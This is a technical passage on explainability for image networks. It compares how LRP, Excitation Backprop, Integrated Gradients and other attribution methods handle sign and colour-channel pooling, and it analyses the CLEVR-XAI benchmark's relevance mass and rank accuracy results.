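Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced, also gives a reason for the specific shares in α1β0. It compares each neuron's actual inputs with a nearby reference point at which the neuron's output is zero. In the example neuron, the three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1. Suppose the two inputs with positive contributions shrink in proportion while the third stays fixed. Once they have shrunk by three quarters, the contributions are 0.75, 0.25 and −1, and the output is 0. The first two contributions have dropped by 2.25 and 0.75, which are their α1β0 shares. If all three inputs shrink in proportion instead, the output reaches 0 only when every input is 0. The contributions have then changed by 3, 1 and −1, which are the shares under the ε-rule with ε close to 0.

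Whether an input gets negative relevance depends partly on the choice of reference point. Samek, Arras and colleagues warn in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a reference point far from the actual image can cause spurious negative relevance. But they also list a meaningful sign among the properties of a good explanation. If a classifier separates urban scenes from all others, for example, buildings should get positive relevance and trees negative relevance. So in their view, a method should remove negative values caused by a poor reference point but keep those that reflect real evidence against the class.

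In Excitation Backprop, Zhang and colleagues derive the same rule from a random walk that starts at an output neuron and moves down one layer at a time. The walk follows only connections with non-negative weights, and it chooses each one with a probability proportional to its contribution. From the example neuron, it would move to the first input with probability 3/4, to the second with probability 1/4 and never to the third. A neuron's relevance is the probability that the walk passes through it, so it can't be negative.

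Multiplying these probabilities by the neuron's relevance of 3 gives 2.25, 0.75 and 0, the same as α1β0. Several papers therefore treat the two methods as equivalent, including *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which adds an opponent to the walk to account for negative weights. Excitation Backprop starts from a probability of 1 instead of the class score, but this only rescales the map and doesn't affect RMA. The methods also differ slightly in that Zhang and colleagues' formula ignores biases, whereas the α1β0 formula that Arras and colleagues use lets positive biases absorb relevance.

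Zhang and colleagues stop the walk before it reaches the pixels because subtracting the mean can make their pixel values negative. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) notes that the probabilities have the same sum in every layer, so a map can come from any intermediate layer. Arras and colleagues scaled their images to values between 0 and 1, so they could continue to the pixels. The method they report as Excitation Backprop uses the α1β0 rule in every layer and differs from their best LRP setup only in the rule for the input layer.

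Researchers may also leave out negative contributions for a practical reason. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, applied LRP to a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They argue that healthy tissue can lower the disease score, so when β is above zero, a small damaged area may get less relevance just because healthy tissue surrounds it. Because early Alzheimer's disease can be highly localised, they focused on β = 0, which shows all positive contributions regardless of their surroundings. The resulting map shows which areas supported the diagnosis, but not which areas counted against it.

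### Which methods keep the sign

Other methods also produce non-negative maps, but for different reasons:

| Method | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with α1β0, with or without the box rule | Non-negative if the explained score is positive | Every message is a positive share |
| Excitation Backprop | Non-negative | The values are probabilities |
| Grad-CAM | Non-negative | The last step sets negative values to zero |
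| Squared gradients | Non-negative | Squares cannot be negative |
| VarGrad | Non-negative | Variances cannot be negative |
| LRP with the ε-rule, γ-rule or α2β1 | Signed | Opposing contributions get relevance of the opposite sign |
| Gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Signed | Derivatives can be negative |
| Deconvnet, Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | Signed | The last backward step uses first-layer weights, which can be negative |
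| KernelSHAP | Signed | Regression coefficients can be negative |

High values mean different things in these non-negative maps. In Grad-CAM and α1β0 maps, they indicate support for the class. A squared gradient shows how sensitive the class score is to a pixel but loses the sign, so derivatives of 3 and −3 both become 9. VarGrad shows only how much the derivative varies between noisy copies of the image. If a pixel's derivative is 5 in every copy, its VarGrad value is 0, even though the score depends on it. If the derivatives are −1, 0 and 1, the VarGrad value is 2/3, even though their mean is 0.

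A signed map doesn't necessarily show evidence against the class either. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out that Deconvnet discards negative signals at every ReLU and doesn't normalise the rest, so the relation between its values and the class score is unclear. The final step can still produce negative values, but they don't recover the discarded evidence.

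### What a non-negative map leaves out

The α1β0 rule discards negative contributions at every layer, before they can offset positive ones, so its map is not just a signed map with the negative values removed. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and two neurons whose outputs add up to the score. A contributes 2 to the first neuron and −2 to the second, while B contributes 1 and 3. The neurons' outputs are 3 and 1, so the score is 4. Removing A changes the outputs to 1 and 3 but leaves the score at 4.

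With ε close to 0, the ε-rule gives A a relevance of 0 and B a relevance of 4, which matches this result. The α1β0 rule gives A and B 2 each. It includes A's contribution to the first neuron but leaves out the equal and opposite effect on the second. If the mask contains only B, the ε map has an RMA of 1 and the α1β0 map has an RMA of 0.5, even though both maps are non-negative and have the same total.

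Ignoring negative weights can also hide evidence for the class. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, suppose a neuron that detects muzzles has an output of 1 and lowers the "tiger cat" score by 1. The dog's muzzle contributes 3 to this neuron and the cat's short nose contributes −2. The ε-rule gives the neuron a relevance of −1, which it splits into −3 for the dog's muzzle and +2 for the cat's nose. The cat's nose gets positive relevance because it reduces the output of a neuron that lowers the "tiger cat" score. α1β0 gives the neuron no relevance, so neither effect appears in the map.

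A map that omits negative evidence can hide a network's reliance on the background. Bassi and colleagues studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images for different diagnoses often come from different hospitals, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital from the background of the image. The background might lower the scores of the other diagnoses, and an α1β0 map of those scores would not show this. A map of the winning diagnosis could have all its relevance on the lungs, and therefore an RMA of 1, even though the background influenced the decision.

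Bassi and colleagues wanted to train networks to ignore the background by penalising any relevance there. To save time, they explained the scores of all the diagnoses in a single map. With the ε-rule, positive background relevance from one score could cancel negative relevance from another and go unpenalised. α1β0 avoids this but misses negative evidence, so one version of their method computes both maps for every training image and penalises background relevance in each.

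## How are colour channels combined, and which rules suit which methods?

Channel pooling must turn a pixel's three relevances into one non-negative number. Many formulas can do this, and none was standard in the literature, so Arras and colleagues tried ten.

### The ten rules

In the table, $R_i$ is the relevance of channel $i$, and $R_i^+$ is $R_i$ with negative values set to zero. Each of the last three columns shows the result of every rule for one pixel, whose red, green and blue relevances are in the column heading.

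| Rule | Formula | 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 | −0.5, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum,pos | $\max(0, \sum_i R_i)$ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| sum,abs | $\lvert \sum_i R_i \rvert$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| l1-norm | $\sum_i \lvert R_i \rvert$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| max-norm | $\max_i \lvert R_i \rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l2-norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}$ | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| l2-norm-sq | $\sum_i R_i^2$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
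| pos,l1-norm | $\sum_i R_i^+$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| pos,max-norm | $\max_i R_i^+$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| pos,l2-norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i^+)^2}$ | 0.510 | 0.3 | 0.592 |
| pos,l2-norm-sq | $\sum_i (R_i^+)^2$ | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The two sum rules add the channels first and then deal with the sign of the total. The norm rules ignore the sign of each channel, and the rules that begin with "pos" apply the same norms after setting negative channels to zero. Both sum,pos and pos,l1-norm add channels and remove negative values, but they do so in a different order. The first pixel gets 0.3 under sum,pos and 0.6 under pos,l1-norm, because its negative green channel offsets part of the red only when the channels are added first.

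Arras's published code computes the first six rules for every image and writes a table with the highest-scoring rule at the top. To apply one of the "pos" rules, a user can set the negative channel values to zero and then run the code with the matching norm.

### From ten rules to four

If no channel is negative, taking absolute values or setting negative values to zero changes nothing. The rules sum,pos, sum,abs, l1-norm and pos,l1-norm then all give the plain sum, and each of the other three norms gives the same value with or without "pos". That leaves four different rules: the sum, the maximum, the l2-norm and its square. For the pixel in the last column they give 0.9, 0.5, 0.592 and 0.35. Since LRP with α1β0 gives no negative channel values at any pixel, its map can have at most four different mass scores under the ten rules.

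A signed map can have ten different mass accuracy scores, one for each rule, because no two rules give the same pair of values for the two signed pixels in the table. Squaring doesn't affect rank accuracy, so a signed map has only up to eight different rank accuracy scores, and a non-negative map up to three.

Some signed maps have identical channels, so several pooling rules give them the same score. When KernelSHAP removes whole patches of an image, for example, all three channels of a pixel get the same relevance r. Every rule then gives a constant multiple of |r|, r², r⁺ or (r⁺)². The constant doesn't affect RMA, so there are only four possible scores. Grad-CAM produces a single value per pixel and needs no pooling.

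These counts matter because Arras and colleagues kept the highest-scoring rule for each method and measure (for mass accuracy, usually one of the squared rules). The reported score was therefore the best of ten for Integrated Gradients, the best of four for an α1β0 map and the only one for Grad-CAM. With almost 40,000 questions, chance can't explain much of the difference between two rules, so the extra options help a signed method mainly because it can be scored under more definitions of relevance.

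The gradient could be pooled in more ways than the other methods, because the benchmark also included a version that squares each derivative before pooling. Summing these squares gives the same result as applying l2-norm-sq to the ordinary derivatives. Applying l2-norm-sq to the squares sums fourth powers, so a derivative three times as large as another counts 81 times as much.

### When channels cancel

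For a signed map, the rule can determine whether the background has any relevance. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and the score is the sum of all red values minus the sum of all green values. Each of the object's 100 pixels has a red value of 0.8 and a green value of 0.1. The other 900 pixels are grey, with a value of 0.5 in every channel.

The score is 70, and all of it comes from the object, because red and green cancel in every grey pixel. If the grey pixels turned black, the score would still be 70. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and LRP with ε close to 0 all produce the same map here. Each object pixel gets relevances of 0.8, −0.1 and 0, and each grey pixel gets 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The α1β0 rule keeps only the red contributions and rescales them to add up to 70. Against the object's mask, which has a mask share of 0.1, the two maps score as follows:

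| Pooling rule | RMA of the signed map | RMA of the α1β0 map |
|---|---|---|
| sum,pos and sum,abs | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| l1-norm | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| max-norm | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| l2-norm | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| l2-norm-sq | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| pos,l1-norm, pos,max-norm and pos,l2-norm | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| pos,l2-norm-sq | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Summing gives the right answer because the channels cancel as they do in the score itself. The norms count the −0.5 as support. Under the l1-norm, a grey pixel gets 1.0 and an object pixel only 0.9, so the map scores below chance. The "pos" rules drop the −0.5 but keep the +0.5 it had offset.

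The pooling rule hardly affects the α1β0 map, but that map is wrong under every rule because the green contributions that should cancel the red ones are missing before pooling. For the signed map, the choice between the sum and the l1-norm changes the score from 1 to 0.09. An evaluator who used only α1β0 could miss this effect, since the two rules give identical results for that method.

The example is extreme because its score depends only on a contrast between two colours. Still, a network that answers questions about the colours of objects on a grey surface, as in CLEVR, plausibly contains some filters that respond to such contrasts.

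### Contributions and sensitivities

Summing works in this example because the relevances are contributions to the score, in the same units. A pixel with channel relevances of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 raised the score by 0.3 overall. The two sum rules differ only for pixels whose total is negative: sum,pos sets that total to zero, and sum,abs takes its absolute value.

A norm suits derivatives better than a sum. In the image with the grey background, the gradient map has +1 for red and −1 for green at every pixel, so both sum rules give an empty map and RMA is undefined, even though making any pixel redder would raise the score. A norm gives every pixel the same positive value, so RMA is 0.1, which is fair because the score is equally sensitive to every pixel.

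Each norm of a gradient answers a slightly different question. Suppose a pixel has derivatives of 3, −4 and 0, and its colour may change by a tiny amount t:

- The sum is −1. If all three channels become brighter by t, the score falls by t.
- The max-norm is 4. If the changes to the three channels may add up to no more than t, the score can change by up to 4t, by using the whole change on green.
- The l2-norm is 5. If the colour may move a distance of t in any direction in colour space, the score can change by up to 5t.
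- The l1-norm is 7. If each channel may change by t in either direction, the score can change by up to 7t.

The "pos" rules have no such justification for a gradient map. They keep red's 3 and drop green's −4, although the score is more sensitive to green. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a dark ball on a bright background, where the ball has negative derivatives. A "pos" rule would erase the ball, while taking the absolute value would keep it.

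Samek and colleagues used different rules for different methods in their 2015 comparison of LRP with gradient and Deconvnet maps. They explain that the gradient gives a direction in colour space in which the score rises or falls, which doesn't show whether a region is evidence for or against the class. They therefore pooled the channels of gradient maps with the l2-norm and the max-norm, and did the same for Deconvnet, whose values have no clear relation to the score. For LRP they added the channels, which gives the total relevance of a pixel and allows for negative evidence.

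By this reasoning, sums suit LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, and norms suit the gradient and SmoothGrad. Arras and colleagues instead chose rules by their scores. They pooled the channels because they cared about where the relevance is, not which colour it belongs to. That is sensible for a measure based on masks, but it doesn't settle whether relevances of opposite sign at the same place should cancel.

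### Which rules keep the total

LRP's conservation property applies to the sum over all pixels and channels, so summing each pixel's channels preserves it. Some toolkits take the mean instead, which divides the total by three but leaves RMA unchanged.

For an α1β0 map, only the four rules that reduce to the sum preserve the total. The pixel with relevances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 contributes 0.9 to the class score, but the max-norm gives it 0.5 and the l2-norm 0.592. The size of the reduction depends on how a pixel's relevance is spread over the channels, so it doesn't cancel out in RMA as a uniform factor would. Suppose one pixel has relevances of 0.9, 0 and 0, and another has 0.3 in each channel. Both contribute 0.9 to the score. If only the first is in the mask, RMA is 0.5 with the sum, 0.63 with the l2-norm and 0.75 with either the max-norm or l2-norm-sq.

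These rules therefore favour pixels whose relevance is concentrated in one channel. This might benefit strongly coloured objects on a grey background, though the network's weights also affect how relevance is spread over the channels. An α1β0 map's RMA equals the fraction of distributed relevance inside the mask only if the evaluator sums the channels. The benchmark's LRP scores can't be read as this fraction, because Arras and colleagues computed them with l2-norm-sq.

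For signed maps, none of the ten rules preserves the total in every case. The plain signed sum does, but it can leave a pixel with a negative value, which RMA doesn't allow. In the example with the red object, sum,pos and sum,abs preserve the score of 70 because no pixel has a negative total. If ten of the grey pixels turned green, with a red value of 0.1 and a green value of 0.8, each would contribute −0.7 and the score would be 63. The pooled map would then add up to 70 with sum,pos and 77 with sum,abs. With the l1-norm, the total is 990 even in the original image, where the score is 70.

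The total of an Integrated Gradients map likewise survives only a plain sum.

### A comparison on barley grains

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, tested how much pooling matters outside synthetic scenes. They trained one network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection that discolours barley, and another to detect skinned grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks were about 96% accurate. They then compared four rules for pooling the channels: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the l2-norm. The mean and the maximum keep the sign, so a pixel can still be negative. The other two rules have the same effect on RMA as max-norm and l2-norm in the list of ten.

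One of their tests was pixel flipping, which doesn't need a mask. It replaces the pixels with the highest relevance first and records how far the probability of the class falls. A higher score means a larger fall over the first 20% of pixels. Some of the results for pink fusarium were:

| Method | Mean | Maximum | Largest absolute value | l2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.741 | 0.412 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
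| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.390 | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| LRP (EpsilonPlusFlat) | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.407 | 0.409 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.100 | 0.388 | 0.431 | 0.432 |

Taking the mean across colour channels gave Integrated Gradients the highest score of all the methods in the study and Guided Backprop one of the lowest. Taking the largest absolute value instead put Guided Backprop first. The networks, images and backward passes were the same, so the pooling rule alone changed the ranking. The effect was much smaller for skinned grains, where Guided Backprop scored 0.507 with the mean and 0.557 with the largest absolute value.

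The test may explain why the gradient result seems to contradict the argument that norms suit derivatives. Pixel flipping replaced each pixel with the average value of the image. Tětková and colleagues had masked out the background, so if they filled it with black, this average was darker than most of the grain. Darkening a pixel lowers the score if its derivative is positive, and the signed mean ranks those pixels first. The preference reversed when they compared the maps with an expert's annotations instead. For pink fusarium, the gradient's AUC was 0.731 with the mean and 0.955 with the largest absolute value. The unsigned gradient is therefore useful for locating the pixels that matter, even though the signed one is useful for predicting the effect of darkening a pixel.

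Tětková and colleagues describe EpsilonPlusFlat as robust to the type of pooling. This version of LRP uses the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the flat rule in the first convolutional layer and α1β0 in the other convolutional layers. The flat rule divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, so the three channels of a pixel get the same relevance. The mean and the maximum therefore agree, as do the two unsigned rules. The stability comes largely from the flat rule. EpsilonGammaBox, an LRP version that uses the γ-rule and the box rule but not the flat rule, was less stable. Its AUC was 0.848 with the mean, 0.877 with the maximum and 0.983 with the largest absolute value.

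Equal channels also isolate the effect of removing signs. A version with α2β1 in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer had an AUC of 0.825 with the mean and 0.980 with the largest absolute value. The channels were identical, so cancellation between them cannot explain this gap. Many pixels in the annotated areas probably had negative relevance, so they ranked below the blank background until the absolute value made them positive. The higher score thus came from treating evidence against the class as evidence for it.

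For RMA, the study reports only the largest absolute value and the l2-norm, because the measure is meant for non-negative maps. Each method's RMA scores under these two rules differed by at most 0.011. This is unsurprising because the l2-norm of three numbers is always between 1 and √3 times their largest absolute value. Pooling could still matter for RMA, since both rules treat negative values as support, and the study didn't test sum,pos or any of the "pos" norms with this measure.

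No pooling rule was best for every method. Tětková and colleagues recommend first choosing a rule according to what the map should mean, then looking for a method that works well with it. Arras and colleagues did the reverse, choosing the best rule for each method. Choosing the rule first is sounder for anyone who wants to interpret the map, because a rule chosen for its score may change what the values mean.

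*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2023) reports results on the CLEVR-XAI questions with both pos,l2-norm-sq and max-norm. The same rule can affect methods differently. The "pos" step of pos,l2-norm-sq has no effect on an Excitation Backprop map, but on an Integrated Gradients map it deletes every negative channel value, including those that would have cancelled a positive value in the same pixel.

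## What did the CLEVR-XAI benchmark find?

CLEVR-XAI is the dataset of images, questions and masks on which relevance mass accuracy was first tested. LRP scored highest on it and Grad-CAM lowest. *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) tested LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input with six pooling rules. In February 2021 the same researchers released an expanded version with more methods, four more pooling rules and a second, harder set of questions. A journal version followed in 2022.

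### Scenes, questions and masks

Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 new scenes with the CLEVR generator, which other researchers had built to test how well networks reason about images. Each scene has 3 to 10 objects, 6.5 on average, and every object has one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials.

The generator writes each question as a small program. To find the shape of the tiny cyan thing, the program selects the small objects, keeps the cyan ones, checks that exactly one is left and looks up its shape. Running the program on the generator's description of the scene gives the correct answer and identifies the object that the answer depends on, so nobody has to judge which pixels are relevant.

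Each image has up to four simple questions, one each about shape, colour, size and material. After the researchers discarded ill-posed questions, 39,761 remained. Each question has a mask of its single target object and another of all objects in the scene.

The 100,000 complex questions can involve several objects. One asks for the material of a large purple cube behind a brown cylinder, so the program must find the cylinder before it can find the cube. It is less obvious here what the mask should contain, and Arras and colleagues made four versions:

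| Mask | Contents | Average pixels | Mask share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Objects that the program singles out as the only match, such as the cylinder and the cube | 837 | 0.051 |
| Unique first-non-empty | Also takes in the last non-empty group of objects found before the answer | 1,042 | 0.064 |
| Union | Every object returned by any step of the program | 1,958 | 0.120 |
| All objects | Every object in the scene | 2,650 | 0.162 |

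About a tenth of the complex questions have no "unique" mask, because their programs never single out an object.

### The network

All the maps explain one network, a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers reduce the image to a seven-by-seven grid of cells, and a separate part of the network processes the question. Fully connected layers then process each pair of cells together with the question, add up the results and select one of 28 possible answers. Osman and colleagues picked this design because it was arguably the simplest that did well on CLEVR, and they didn't want a complicated network to obscure the comparison of methods.

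The researchers trained the model on the original CLEVR training set of 70,000 images and almost 700,000 questions. It answered 93.3% of the CLEVR test questions correctly and 98.2% of the simple questions in the new benchmark. Scoring against the masks assumes that the model found the right object, and with accuracy this high, it probably did most of the time.

### How the researchers tuned each method

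Most attribution methods have adjustable settings. Arras and colleagues tried several for each method on the simple questions, using the mask of the single target object, and kept the combination of settings and pooling rule that scored highest. They made this choice separately for mass and rank accuracy. The main results come from the same questions used for tuning, so they show each method at its best. A later section considers whether that comparison is fair. For the complex questions, they reused the chosen settings.

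For mass accuracy, the best pooling rule was `l2-norm-sq` for LRP, Excitation Backprop, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Gradient and Gradient×Input, and `pos,l2-norm-sq` for Integrated Gradients and Deconvnet. For rank accuracy, `max-norm` was best for every method that needed pooling. SmoothGrad and VarGrad used 300 noisy copies of each image.

Because of the separate tuning, a method's two scores can come from two different maps. The best gradient map for rank accuracy used ordinary derivatives, while the best one for mass accuracy used squared derivatives with l2-norm-sq, which together raise the derivatives to the fourth power. Grad-CAM also used the output of a different layer for each measure.

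### Results for simple questions

These are the mean scores for the 39,027 simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last row is the mask share.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
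| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Chance level | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.162 | 0.162 |

LRP's mass score for the target was about 33 times chance. Even Grad-CAM, whose maps start from the coarse seven-by-seven grid, scored more than three times chance. The remaining methods fell in between. Their rank scores for the target were 0.53 for Guided Backprop, 0.52 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.49 for SmoothGrad, 0.46 for VarGrad and 0.31 for Gradient×Input.

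Integrated Gradients ranks first in mass accuracy when the mask contains all objects, but third when it contains only the target. The difference between a method's two scores is the relevance that fell on the wrong objects. Integrated Gradients put 71% of its relevance on the target, 26% on other objects and 3% on the background. LRP put 85% on the target, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background. The two methods therefore differed mainly in how well they distinguished the target from other objects. Grad-CAM put 68% of its relevance on the background.

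Scores for individual images vary widely around the averages, especially for methods based on plain gradients. When the network correctly named the material of a large ball, LRP scored 0.98 and SmoothGrad 0.03. For a similar question about a large block, LRP scored 0.94 and SmoothGrad 0.75. On one complex question, the gradient map scored higher than LRP, 0.93 to 0.72.

Object size accounts for part of the gap between methods. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's mass score rose from 0.09 to 0.29 and its rank score from 0.17 to 0.55. LRP's rank score barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. The chance level is also higher for these targets, at 0.06 or more, but the increase is too small to explain Grad-CAM's gain in rank score.

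Arras and colleagues also scored the colour questions separately. This is a useful check because a network might judge an object's shape partly from its shadow, which lies outside the mask, whereas the colour should be visible on the object itself. The mass scores were:

| Method | Mass, colour questions |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.87 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.64 |
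| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 |
| VarGrad | 0.54 |
| Gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.42 |
| Deconvnet | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 |

LRP, Excitation Backprop, Integrated Gradients, Gradient and Grad-CAM each scored within 0.02 of their results on the full set of simple questions. If shadows had mainly caused the low scores, those scores should have risen more.

### How much the settings mattered

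The 2020 version reports the mass score under every pooling rule, not just the best one. Its LRP maps used the α1β0 rule in all layers, so their best scores match those of Excitation Backprop in the expanded version. In that version, the box rule added 0.05 to LRP's mass accuracy.

| Pooling rule | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | LRP (α1β0 in all layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2-norm-sq | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
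| max-norm | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| l2-norm | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| l1-norm | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| sum,abs | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| sum,pos | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The three methods rank in the same order under each pooling rule in the table, but their scores depend on the rule. LRP puts 80% of its relevance on the target with l2-norm-sq but only 53% with a plain sum, the rule that preserves the class score.

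For the mask of all objects, the highest-scoring method depended on the pooling rule. Integrated Gradients scored 0.97 and LRP 0.90 with l2-norm-sq, but LRP scored slightly higher under the other five rules, for example 0.84 to 0.78 with max-norm.

The baseline image mattered even more for Integrated Gradients. The best baseline had the average colour of the training images at every pixel. With a black baseline, the mass score fell from 0.68 to 0.26 for all correct answers, and from 0.71 to 0.27 for those that the network gave with a probability above 0.9999. These scores are no better than those of Gradient×Input. The score probably fell because the method multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. CLEVR backgrounds are grey and so is the average colour, so this difference is small across most of the background and the relevance there stays low whatever the network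 does. With a black baseline, the difference is large for every grey pixel. Osman and colleagues point out that they knew which colour was uninformative in these scenes, and that the choice may be less clear for real photographs.

They also ran a pixel-flipping test, replacing up to 200 pixels with the average colour and measuring the network's accuracy. LRP did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, and Gradient×Input did poorly. The mask-based test gave the same order, although the average colour again suits a grey scene.

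### Results for complex questions

For the complex questions, Arras and colleagues left out wrong answers and all counting questions, because the network was less reliable at counting. They also left out questions about whether some object exists when the answer was no, since no object in the scene then matches. The mass scores were:

| Method | Unique | Unique first-non-empty | Union | All objects |
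|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Deconvnet | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The methods rank in much the same order as before, which suggests that the simple questions were not a special case. The researchers chose the settings on other questions, so this result is also the better evidence that the ranking did not come from tuning to particular questions.

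Arras and colleagues stress that the scores for LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop fell by less than about 0.08 from the target mask of the simple questions to the "unique" mask. But the "unique" mask is about twice as large, so a map scores higher on it by chance. Relative to the chance level, which is the mask's share of the image, LRP's score fell from 33 times to 16 times, which is still high. Some of that drop is unavoidable because no map can score above 1.

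### What the researchers say about the limits

Arras and colleagues accept that in many cases there is probably no perfect ground truth, and they name shadows as the main gap in their own. They kept realistic lighting anyway so the images would resemble natural ones. They also argue that overlapping objects help, because without overlap a network could learn to recognise shapes from a strip of background around each object, and correct maps would then extend beyond the mask.

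Arras and colleagues don't know whether any method could reach 1.0 on the target masks. The network may be uncertain between objects, in which case a correct map would spread its relevance over several of them. The scores do rise with the network's confidence. In the 2020 version, LRP's mass score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on answers with a probability above 0.9999, and Integrated Gradients' rose from 0.68 to 0.71, though Gradient×Input's stayed at 0.29. In one extreme case, the network correctly identified the size of a small, partly hidden brown ball, but LRP put only 4% of its relevance on the ball and Integrated Gradients 10%. It is hard to tell whether the maps failed or the network guessed. Arras and colleagues reply that any such confusion is the same for every method, so it lowers the scores without invalidating the comparison. That holds if the confusion affects all methods about equally.

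Two further weaknesses are that all the results come from one network with 12 layers and that one of the researchers helped to invent LRP, the method that won. Samek says in an announcement by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, that the team was "extremely happy" with LRP's result. The best remedy for any bias is for others to test rival methods, which they can do with the published masks and scoring code.

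### A conflict with earlier tests

The results contradict several earlier comparisons. In the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed, while the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. On CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM did well, the gradient was mediocre and Grad-CAM came last. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. They found the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop no better than random rankings. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf concluded that LRP, Guided Backprop and similar methods ignore the later layers of a network, so they cannot explain its decisions faithfully.

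Arras and colleagues suspect the first two tests are too far removed from the actual prediction, because they alter the network or retrain it. They suggest that the effect in the third test might dominate only in much deeper networks.

The structure of the Relation Network is a stronger argument against the third objection. The question enters only after the convolutional layers, so a map that ignored all later layers would be the same for every question about an image. If four questions ask about four different objects, the shares of that map on those objects can add up to no more than about 1, so its average score could not exceed about 0.25. LRP scored 0.85, so its maps must depend on the later layers of this network.

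This doesn't answer the objection from Adebayo and colleagues. Guided Backprop's maps could depend on the question and still change too little when the model's weights are randomised. CLEVR-XAI can't detect that fault because it never alters the weights.

### The journal version and the benchmark in 2026

The journal version appeared in *Information Fusion* under a new title that begins with the dataset's name. The dataset's page, *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), gives the same numbers of questions and masks as the expanded preprint. The journal abstract gives the number of methods as ten, but Samek says eleven in the BIFOLD announcement. The dataset's page lists ten because it leaves out Excitation Backprop.

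Researchers still use the images in 2026, but not always for the original task. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tested a new method on an ordinary image classifier, which takes no question as input. The correct answer for a CLEVR scene depends on the question, so a classifier trained on the images alone reached only about 58% accuracy. Katakam therefore kept only scenes in which at least 60% of the objects shared the queried material, and trained a ResNet-18 network to decide whether most objects were metal or rubber. The network was right 91.5% of the time. The mask contained all objects, including those of the other material.

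The new method, AGOP-Weighted, multiplies each derivative by a weight that is larger for pixels with large derivatives across the training set. A variant called AGOP-Global uses only these training-set averages, so it gives every image the same map. The mass scores for 500 test images were:

| Map | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.169 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.166 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.165 |
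| Gradient | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.154 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.151 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.151 |

Every score is within about 0.015 of the random map's, and the mask share is 0.162. Integrated Gradients had scored 0.97 with the same kind of mask in the original benchmark. In a measure of overlap, AGOP-Weighted scored 0.129, Integrated Gradients 0.109 and the random map 0.130, so the 18% advantage Katakam reports for AGOP-Weighted over Integrated Gradients still leaves it no better than the random map. In the pointing game, the peak of the Integrated Gradients map hit an object in 29% of images, against 16% for the random map, but otherwise the experiment barely separates the methods from chance. Its scores also aren't evidence for or against the original ranking, because it used a different task, network, pooling and baseline (Katakam used black for Integrated Gradients).

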